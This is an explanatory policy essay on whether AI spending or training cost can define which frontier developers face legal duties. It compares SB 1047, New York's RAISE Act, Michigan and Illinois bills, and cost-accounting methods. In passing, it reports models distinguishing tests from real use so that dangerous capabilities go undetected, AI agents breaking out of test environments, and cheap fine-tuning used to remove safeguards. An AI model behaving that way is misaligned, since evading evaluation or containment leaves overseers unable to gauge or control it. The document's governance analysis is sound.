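# Using AI research and development spending as a regulatory threshold

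## Why a law might use spending to pick out frontier AI developers

A spending threshold is an amount of spending above which legal duties begin. Legislators have proposed such thresholds in artificial intelligence (AI) to single out the few companies that build the most capable models and give them duties that smaller firms don't have, such as testing models for safety before release or promptly reporting accidents. A model-level test is based on the cost of a single model, for example "models expected to cost over £100 million". A developer-level test is based on the total that a company and its affiliates spend in a year, for instance on AI research and development.

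The target in either case is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. No British law or bill appears to have used the £100 million wording, but it is a fair test case because it closely resembles $100 million clauses in two American bills, California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act. It is hard to write a law that covers frontier developers but not companies that only use someone else's model, such as an insurer sorting its claims.

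### How developers build a large model, and what it costs

Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make up a large model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can do many things but is awkward to use.

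Post-training is further training that makes the base model useful. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images, usually at much lower cost. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation is a shortcut in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer or an action, which happens each time someone uses it. Every stage uses compute, the computing work that chips do, which can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in money.

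Which stage of development uses the most computing depends on whether one counts only the final training runs or all the work behind a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of fairly small open models. The runs that produced the released models took 1.49 million chip-hours, of which a single pretraining run took about 1.05 million. But those final runs made up only 18% of the total, and the rest went on experiments, failed runs and comparisons of training recipes. OpenAI's spending seems to follow the same pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the company spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs behind released models.

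Pretraining's lead over post-training may also be shrinking. The version of Olmo 3's larger model that reasons at length before answering took 17 times as much energy to post-train as the ordinary version. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds by extrapolation that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of the total budget as that budget grows. Reinforcement learning can still add a lot of capability for a small sum. The Chinese electronics firm Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it spent $2.6 million, less than 3% of £100 million, on reinforcement learning for its larger model, whose score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during that training.

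A single inference request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service handles so many requests that inference can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. A compute count that included both would partly measure how many customers a company has.

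The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A threshold of £100 million is therefore at least roughly the right size. It is far beyond a university's budget, and leading developers should exceed it.

### Why governments want duties for a handful of developers

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie wants the government to keep that promise, arguing that developers are the ones able to act. A regulator could require the company that trains a model to make it resist attempts to talk it out of its safeguards, rather than impose that requirement on thousands of businesses that use the model but have neither the expertise nor the means to comply. Only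 the developer can reduce some harms, such as a model's usefulness to someone building a biological weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute studies such dangers, but oliritchie notes that it cannot compel a company to cooperate or respond if it finds a serious risk.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of controls on training and internal use. In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported a new government clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, though 10 Downing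 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him as asking the companies for transparency, not ordering it. Any binding version would have to specify which companies it covers.

A law might use spending rather than tests for dangerous capabilities to pick out developers, mainly because test results come late and nobody can fully trust them. The *International AI Safety Report* says that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected. A duty that begins at release would also come too late for incidents like those the Commons committee mentions, in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

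*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the term "determination time" for the moment at which a quantity first becomes measurable. Developers can estimate training compute for their own budgets before training starts, but evaluation results exist only after development, and effects on the public only after release. A rule about how to handle training data, for example, is hard to impose on a developer who learns only after release that the rule applied. A budget exists early enough for such a rule to be imposed, and I think this is the main attraction of a spending test.

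### Thresholds as proxies

The same report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. American law, for example, treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important. Assets are a proxy for the danger a bank poses, which can't be measured directly, and the last billion does not itself make a bank dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary.

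AI spending is an indirect proxy for risk. Money buys compute, more training compute tends to give a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That warning concerns compute, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, and spending is less direct still. Falling prices alone can weaken the connection between spending and risk, because £100 million buys more compute each year, so developers can build increasingly capable models without reaching a threshold fixed in pounds.

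The literature on thresholds suggests five things to ask of a good one, and money does unevenly on them.

- It should track risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, but would not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Money inherits that correlation and adds noise, since two developers can pay different prices for the same work.
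- Developers should be able to measure it early. Here money does well, for the reason above.
- Outsiders should be able to check it. The California report points to an AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Invoices help. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, observe that when a developer buys services from an outside provider, the compute behind them may be unknown while the price is auditable.
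- It should be hard to manipulate. Machine-generated data is cheap and heavy on compute, whereas human-written data is expensive and needs no compute, so a developer facing a money test can swap one for the other. Casper and colleagues want separate cost and compute triggers partly for this reason.
- It should spare everyone else. Small firms and universities never come near £100 million. Large firms in other industries might, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI at all.

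*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that don't need regulation given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that it should have included. If the objective is to prevent catastrophic misuse of frontier models, a rule that catches a bank for spending £120 million on a fraud detector is over-inclusive, because the detector can do little besides flag odd payments. A rule that misses a small company because the company spent only £5 million distilling a near-frontier model is under-inclusive.

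Cheap models of that sort are plausible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, though Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the stronger model from which V3 was partly distilled. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk too. Raising the spending threshold spares more banks but misses more companies that distill models, and lowering it does the reverse, so only better wording can reduce both errors at once.

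### The words that need a definition

Whether a developer meets a per-model spending threshold can depend on what counts as one model. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Suppose a base model costs £80 million and three products built on it each need £15 million of post-training. A regulator who counts only each product's own post-training gets £15 million per product. Adding the base gives £95 million per product, still below the threshold. Treating the whole family as one model gives £125 million, which brings the developer into scope. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families for this sort of reason, but leave the details open.

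A test based on expected spending can apply early, but the law needs to specify who estimates the spending and when. SB 1047 would have relied on cloud-computing prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". But a developer can budget £90 million in good faith, below the threshold, and end up spending £120 million, above it. Unless the law sets a point for revising the estimate, that developer stays out of scope or enters it too late for the duties to be of much use. Overruns seem likely because the work involves so much trial and error. In each of Olmo 3's post-training stages, over 90% of the compute went on development rather than the final run.

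The "cost" of a model might mean the cost of the final training run alone or also of everything that led up to it, and it might or might not include wages, data and chips. If the ratio of total computing cost to final-run cost were the same as for Olmo 3, a final run of £20 million would imply about £112 million of computing in total. The model would then exceed a £100 million threshold if all the computing counted, but reach only a fifth of it if just the final run counted.

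A law could apply its threshold to a developer's yearly "AI research and development spending" instead of the cost of each model's final training run. This would change which developers are covered. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research computing over a year. Denain and Wu attribute 22.6% of that, or about $32 million, to final training runs for all its released models together. A $100 million threshold would therefore cover MiniMax if it applied to yearly spending, but none of the company's models would come close if it applied to the cost of final training runs.

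The new phrase also has gaps, the first being the meaning of "AI". Schuett finds existing definitions highly over-inclusive and vague, since a phrase like "able to achieve goals in the world" covers game-playing programs. Schuett advises lawmakers not to use the term "AI" to define a law's scope. In a spending test, a loose definition could count a retailer's spending on inventory forecasts.

Spending on research and development can be hard to separate from spending on serving customers. During reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of attempts, which Morrison and colleagues describe as functionally identical to large-scale inference. A company could use the same chips to run the same model for a training experiment in the morning and for paying customers in the afternoon. These uses differ only in purpose, and the first evidence of purpose is the company's own records.

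Finally, the law has to specify whose spending counts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud providers, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies with vast numbers of chips. Epoch AI notes that only some of those chips go to the frontier labs. If the law counts only the lab's own accounts, the parent can pay for the lab's research without that spending being counted. If it counts the whole group, the total also includes Google's spending on AI for maps and advertising.

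## Spending tests in laws and bills since 2024

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut each model down, and assess before release whether it could help someone cause mass casualties. According to the blogger thezvi in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the bill at first covered any model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), plus any model likely to be as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. An amendment removed the capability test and added a $100 million cost condition to the compute test.

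Wiener wanted to reassure small companies. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that the senator announced the change at a town hall and stressed that the bill was not aimed at people who build smaller models. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said it targeted "an extraordinarily small number of companies" that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Founders can apply a $100 million threshold more easily than a FLOP count, which means little to most of them.

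The amended text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 FLOP, where that much computing cost more than $100 million "using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The developer had to make a reasonable calculation of this cost.

SB 1047 would have valued every training run at the market rate for compute, whether the developer owned its chips or rented them, and would not have counted wages or data licences. The $100 million clause was therefore in effect a second compute threshold, expressed in dollars, rather than a measure of the developer's spending.

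The two thresholds coincide when cloud computing costs $1 per 10^18 FLOP, because 10^26 FLOP then costs $100 million. Above that price, every model over the compute threshold is also over the cost threshold, so the dollar figure has no effect. Below it, the dollar figure determines which models are covered. At 50 cents per 10^18 FLOP, for instance, a model of 10^26 FLOP costs $50 million and is exempt, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied. Cheaper chips would therefore have exempted larger and larger models. The bill added slightly to this effect by raising the $100 million every year from 2026 in line with Californian consumer prices, which have little to do with the price of computing.

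The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, points out that a state body could have changed the bill's compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold. If models of 10^26 FLOP became cheap and turned out to be dangerous, legislators might have to act again. The analysis also presents this rigidity as an advantage, because no regulator could extend the bill to cheaper models. The issue was not urgent, since the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the compute threshold and the bill would have covered none of them.

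### The separate sum for fine-tuning

SB 1047 had a lower figure for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one, with all of a developer's duties, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million at market prices. Wiener added the dollar figure in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another of the bill's sponsors, explains the figure as protection for people who adapt open models and emphasises that no agency could change it.

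That last point was probably the main purpose. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so anyone over the compute threshold would also have been far over $10 million. The $10 million threshold would have mattered only if the price of compute fell by more than two-thirds, or if the state agency with power over the compute threshold set it much lower.

The Assembly committee's staff had a more basic worry, that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour at almost no cost. They cite OpenAI's statement that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. No threshold in the millions of dollars will catch fine-tuning on that scale. The bill addressed this by leaving the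 original developer responsible for copies that other people had modified cheaply.

The amended text still left a gap. It counted a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, if someone spent $50,000 on fine-tuning a covered model to remove its safeguards, the result was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might have interpreted the text differently, but the error came from adding a dollar figure to a definition that already had a compute figure.

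### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, treats cost and compute as the same kind of threshold and contrasts both with evaluating "the system's actual risks". He argues that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models" may prove just as dangerous. He also objects that the bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

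The objection about small models is fair against any test of size. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the same model can answer a question about recipes and a question about pathogens, and a developer that has to take precautions before release can't know which questions people will ask. Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, but did not propose another threshold.

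Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the law as "commonsense guardrails". SB 53 keeps the 10^26 FLOP test but has no training-cost clause, although the veto message had criticised cost and compute together. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small, specialised and dangerous model would fall outside SB 53, as it would have fallen outside SB 1047.

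### New York's RAISE Act as first passed

New York's legislature passed a similar cost test in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a "compute cost" above $100 million. Its definition of compute cost was narrower than SB 1047's, covering only computing "used in the final training run of a model", valued at average published US cloud prices when that training began. A developer whose final runs made up 18% of its computing, as they did for Olmo 3, could therefore use about $550 million of computing on a model and still report a compute cost of $99 million.

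The RAISE Act also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate set no minimum, so even a very cheap distilled model could have qualified.

The journalist Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, reports that legislators included the distillation rule so that New York's law would cover companies like DeepSeek. As worded, the Act might well have missed them. Its duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning someone who had trained at least one frontier model and whose compute costs for training frontier models totaled more than $100 million. Training one frontier model from scratch was enough to meet the cost condition, because that model alone cost more than $100 million. At $6 million per model,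 slightly more than DeepSeek reported for V3, a company that only distilled models would have had to train 17 of them before the Act imposed any duties. The distillation rule also applied only if the stronger model itself exceeded 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, so a developer could distill from an already distilled model without coming under the rule.

### Michigan and Illinois

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses no FLOP count. It defines a "large developer" as one that has developed a foundation model with computing power costing at least $5 million and has also developed one or more foundation models in the previous 12 months with computing power costing at least $100 million in total. This is close to a developer-level test, though it counts only computing costs and does not mention affiliates. Legiplex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2025) records that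 the bill got through a committee in September 2025 and was referred again a week later.

The bill has no FLOP threshold, so it relies on the term "foundation model" to exclude ordinary businesses. It defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks. A bank that spends $120 million on a fraud detector is not covered, because the detector is not general.

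Under the 12-month window, a developer that finishes a $150 million model one spring and then stops training drops out of scope the following spring, even if millions of people still use the model. It is also unclear whether the computing power with which a company "developed" a model includes what it used on failed experiments, and the answer would determine whether MiniMax is in scope.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill numbered SB 3444, defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 FLOP *or* has a compute cost above $100 million. These are the usual two figures, but joined by "or" instead of "and", so a model above 10^26 FLOP stays covered however cheap it becomes. The bill does not define compute cost, so the developer could choose which runs to include and at what prices.

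SB 3444 also gives developers a reason to want to be covered. It would shield them from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage, provided they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company with a $90 million model would therefore have an incentive to find another $10 million of costs. Anyone drafting a cost test needs to know whether developers would benefit from higher or lower cost figures.

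The wording of the four spending tests differs as follows.

| Bill | Sum | Computing that counts | Price | Relation to FLOP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as amended in August 2024 | Over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | Training or fine-tuning the model | Average cloud price at the start | Both required |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over $100 million; over $5 million for distilled models | Final training run | Average published US cloud price at the start | Both required, except for distilled models |
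| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $5 million for one model and $100 million in 12 months | Developing foundation models | US cloud price at the time of use | No FLOP test |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Over $100 million | Undefined | Undefined | Either is enough |

### New York drops its cost test

The RAISE Act's cost test was on New York's statute book for a little over three months before amendments removed it. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent the legislature a version with the original text crossed out and replaced by language close to SB 53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original Act later that month, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

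The replacement, from the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the old article and enacts a new one. A frontier model is now a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the replacement removed the old dollar threshold and the distillation rule.

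The change both widened and narrowed the law. Without the cost condition, the law covers any general-purpose model that passes 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million, which the original Act would have exempted. The compute count now includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company can no longer leave out a shared base model's training when it counts compute for each product built on that model. The law now covers a distilled model only if that model passes 10^26 FLOP itself.

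The amendment helped startups with large budgets and few customers the most. Under the original Act, a company that had spent $400 million on training a frontier model and had $50 million of revenue would have been a large developer with the full set of duties, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, it still has to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents within 72 hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It does not have to write or follow a safety framework until its revenue grows.

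Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite. In a memorandum issued with her signature, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This objection fits the Act's vaguer duties, such as "appropriate safeguards", better than it fits the cost test, which specified a training run, a price and a date. Her second reason was consistency with California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her on creating a "unified benchmark" with the state. Consistency mattered more than usual that month because President Trump had just signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a light national standard.

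AI companies and startups had also been urging New York to copy SB 53. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running advertisements against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who introduced the RAISE Act. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought the fund had "scared" Hochul, while the governor's spokesperson said campaign donations had no effect on government decisions. Neither Hochul's stated reasons nor the reported lobbying included an argument that $100 million of compute was hard to measure or easy to dodge.

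Illinois then enacted the same two thresholds in SB 315, a separate bill from SB 3444. The law applies to models above 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California, New York and Illinois now all have frontier AI laws, and none uses a model's cost to decide who is covered.

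### Britain has no figure yet

No British Act, bill or government announcement up to early December 2026 appears to set a monetary threshold for duties on AI developers. Most people in the field could name the "handful of companies" in Labour's 2024 manifesto, but the phrase gives no test for whether a particular company is included. In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that a British law should use compute to define its scope. There was still no bill in August 2026, when oliritchie called on the government to deliver the manifesto promise.

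The government's actions since then don't need a threshold. Under the inspection clause that Smith reported, officials could choose the companies one by one. Burnham's November call for outside checks was a request, so nobody had to define exactly who it covered. A general duty with penalties is different, because a company has to be able to find out in advance whether it must comply.

If ministers wrote such a duty using the £100 million wording, they would have to settle several questions about what "expected to cost" means. Under SB 1047, the RAISE Act and Michigan's bill, cost meant the market price of the developer's computing, regardless of what it actually paid. In ordinary English, a model's cost also includes salaries and data, and any discount from the cloud provider reduces it. A British court would probably start from that ordinary meaning unless the Act defined cost differently.

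UK ministers would also be adopting a test that California and New York have both tried and abandoned. New York abandoned it largely to match California, a reason that doesn't apply in the UK. The Assembly committee's warning about SB 1047 is much more relevant, because only Parliament could change a figure written into an Act, unless the Act let ministers change it by regulation.

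## What the cost of a model includes

Suppose a developer spends a total of £215 million on a new model, from the first small experiments to release. Whether the developer has passed a £100 million threshold depends on which of the costs listed below the law counts. The listed sums are invented.

| Cost in £ million | Final run | End-to-end training | All technical costs | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
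| Final pretraining run | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Post-training | – | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Failed and discarded runs | – | – | 25 | 25 |
| Small experiments | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Synthetic data and a teacher model | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Purchased human data | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| Safety-only testing | – | – | – | 5 |
| Staff | – | – | – | 45 |
| **Total** | **60** | **80** | **165** | **215** |
| Total if computing costs 40% less | 36 | 48 | 103 | 153 |

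The original RAISE Act counted only the final training run, so this model's cost under it would have been £60 million, or £80 million if a court treated post-training as part of the run. Either figure would leave the developer below the threshold. A court that gave "cost" its ordinary meaning would arrive at £215 million for the same model.

Real developers may spend more than this on work that never reaches the released model. The first five rows cover computing and total £155 million, about 1.9 times the £80 million spent on end-to-end training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts that multiple at between 1.2 and 4, based mainly on models released between 2020 and 2022. By Denain and Wu's figures, it was about ten for OpenAI in 2024. At that ratio, a developer that spent £80 million on final training would spend more than £800 million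 on research computing.

Much of that research isn't specific to one model, so its cost is hard to attribute. An experiment on filtering data, for example, might help with three models. If the £30 million of small experiments in the table served three models equally, the share for this model would be £10 million and its technical total would be £145 million. Developers will decide how to divide the cost of shared work if the law doesn't specify a method.

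Staff costs are also hard to count, because staff receive part of their pay in company shares. Cottier and colleagues looked at four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs, or roughly a fifth to a third without the shares. If a law counted the shares, a rise in the company's valuation would make the same researchers, and so the same model, more expensive.

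### Rented chips, owned chips and electricity

The totals also depend on what an hour of computing costs. The simplest method is to multiply the number of chip-hours by a cloud provider's hourly price, which includes electricity, networking and the provider's profit. This overstates the cost for developers that own their chips or have negotiated a private rate.

Cottier and colleagues prefer to start from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and to charge a training run for the value the hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The charge is then approximately

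cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. Electricity comes on top. Take a chip that costs $30,000 new, including its share of the server and network. The formula gives about $1.10 an hour, compared with a typical rent of around $2. If the owner's accountants wrote the chip off evenly over six years instead, the charge would be about 57 cents. A law that used this basis would need to fix the rate of depreciation too.

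Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, costs were on average about twice as high when calculated from cloud prices as when calculated from depreciated hardware and electricity. A difference that large would put the invented developer below the threshold, even under a rule that counts failed runs and experiments. If its own chips cost 40% less than rented ones, its computing cost falls from £155 million to £93 million, and its technical total from £165 million to £103 million. The total falls just below £100 million if they cost 42% less, and to £87.5 million if they cost half as much.

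Some chips have no purchase price because their maker doesn't sell them. Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, and only rents them out. For the fourth generation, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 per chip and a price of $12,119 for an equivalent chip on the open market, and they used an average of about $5,200. A regulator would also have to choose a figure, with much less information than Google has.

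A company that already owns its chips might argue that another training run costs it only the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to $25 million to $62 million, while Epoch AI puts the full training cost at $490 million. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, and counting only electricity would exempt it.

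Counting hardware purchases in full overstates a model's cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost around $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and electricity. The gap is likely to be large for new facilities too, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The chips in such a data centre will train many models and serve many customers, and counting their full price towards one model would put almost any model trained there over the threshold.

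Honest figures for the cost of GPT-4 differ widely depending on what they include. The final training run comes to $40 million on the depreciated basis. With experiments and other development work included, hardware comes to $90 million, and adding staff takes the total well above $100 million. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman didn't name a model, but if he meant GPT-4, his statement could still be consistent with the $40 million estimate, which covers only the final run.

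In Epoch AI's table of training costs, which uses depreciated hardware and 2023 dollars, Grok 4 is the only model above $100 million, at about $500 million. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is next at $50 million. The table omits some expensive models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose cost outsiders can only estimate as a range. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, and OpenAI knows its own chip count, but the twofold range in the price per chip-hour would remain even with perfect records.

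The gap between the two ways of calculating cost also changes with the market. For Grok 4, rental prices and the cost of depreciated hardware plus power both give $490 million, so a regulator can't use a standard discount to convert one figure into the other.

The market rental price, which SB 1047 used, seems the best of these for a statute. Two developers that do the same work get the same figure, whether they own or rent their chips, and nobody has to inspect a confidential contract. A law that used it would have to name a price list, because a run of 50 million chip-hours costs £75 million at £1.50 an hour and £150 million at £3.

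### Which costs should count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for this kind of accounting, and their approach produces the £165 million total. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends a much narrower count. Its rules are for counting compute rather than money, but they are fairly easy to apply to the table and give about £80 million.

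Casper and colleagues and the Forum disagree most clearly about failed runs. Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count every technical cost the developer incurs to reach the final system. The Forum would leave out discarded versions and branches, because information from them is not explicitly included in the final model. A decent argument for leaving them out is that if two developers release equally capable models and one needed three attempts, that developer has not built anything more dangerous. Yet if failed runs count, it might be the only one with legal duties.

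But developers learn from failed runs, and they choose the recipe for the final run partly based on what went wrong in earlier ones. Casper and colleagues also worry about gaming, since developers could shift costs into whatever the count leaves out. Which count is better depends on the purpose of the threshold. The Forum's count suits a regulator who wants to guess what one model can do. The broad count is better for finding the developers with the money and know-how to work at the frontier, which is what a spending threshold is mostly good for.

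The Forum would also exclude recomputation, where a developer saves memory by calculating intermediate results twice instead of storing them. This makes sense when counting compute, because the repeated operations add nothing to the model's abilities. It works badly when counting spending, because cloud providers charge by the chip-hour and do not list which operations were repeats.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, takes a position in between. It proposes counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, then allowing specific exclusions. In the table, that covers at least the £80 million of end-to-end training. If it also covered the £20 million for synthetic data and the teacher model, the total would be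 exactly £100 million, and the developer would be in scope only if the law said "at least £100 million" rather than "over £100 million".

#### Teacher models

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, separates three costs: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs. Rules usually count only the student's training, and the omission can be large. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute.

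The Forum counts several models as one only if the developer trained them together, at least partly end to end. This rule is meant for cases like a chatbot with a separate safety filter, where the combined cost would be of little use to a regulator. Casper and colleagues point out that the rule also excludes the cost of a teacher model from the cost of a model distilled from it. By contrast, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act include the teacher's compute in the distilled model's total, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

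Suppose a £200 million teacher model has five student models that cost £3 million each. A regulator could count the teacher's full cost toward each student, for a total of £203 million each, or split it evenly, for £43 million each. Counting the full cost seems right, because a student doesn't become less capable when its developer trains another from the same teacher. But a tiny model for a phone could then count as a £203 million model, so lawmakers might want to exempt students that have clearly lost the teacher's dangerous abilities.

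Casper and colleagues' first principle closes the distillation loophole for a developer that trains its own teacher model, but leaves most of it open for one that uses another company's. They count the costs a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships. A developer that buys £5 million of answers from a rival's £500 million model would therefore add £5 million to its total, not £505 million.

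#### Open models and safety work

The second principle exempts free, openly available resources. Records of how open models and datasets were made are often incomplete, and because anyone can download them, they give no developer a special advantage. The Forum agrees. Casper and colleagues add an exception for anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before development began. Otherwise the hypothetical developer could publish its £60 million base model, download it again, and start counting its spending from zero.

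Under the exemption, if a company takes an open model worth £300 million and spends £20 million improving it, the resulting model counts as costing only £20 million. Casper and colleagues mention SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning as one possible way to handle such cases, but don't recommend an approach.

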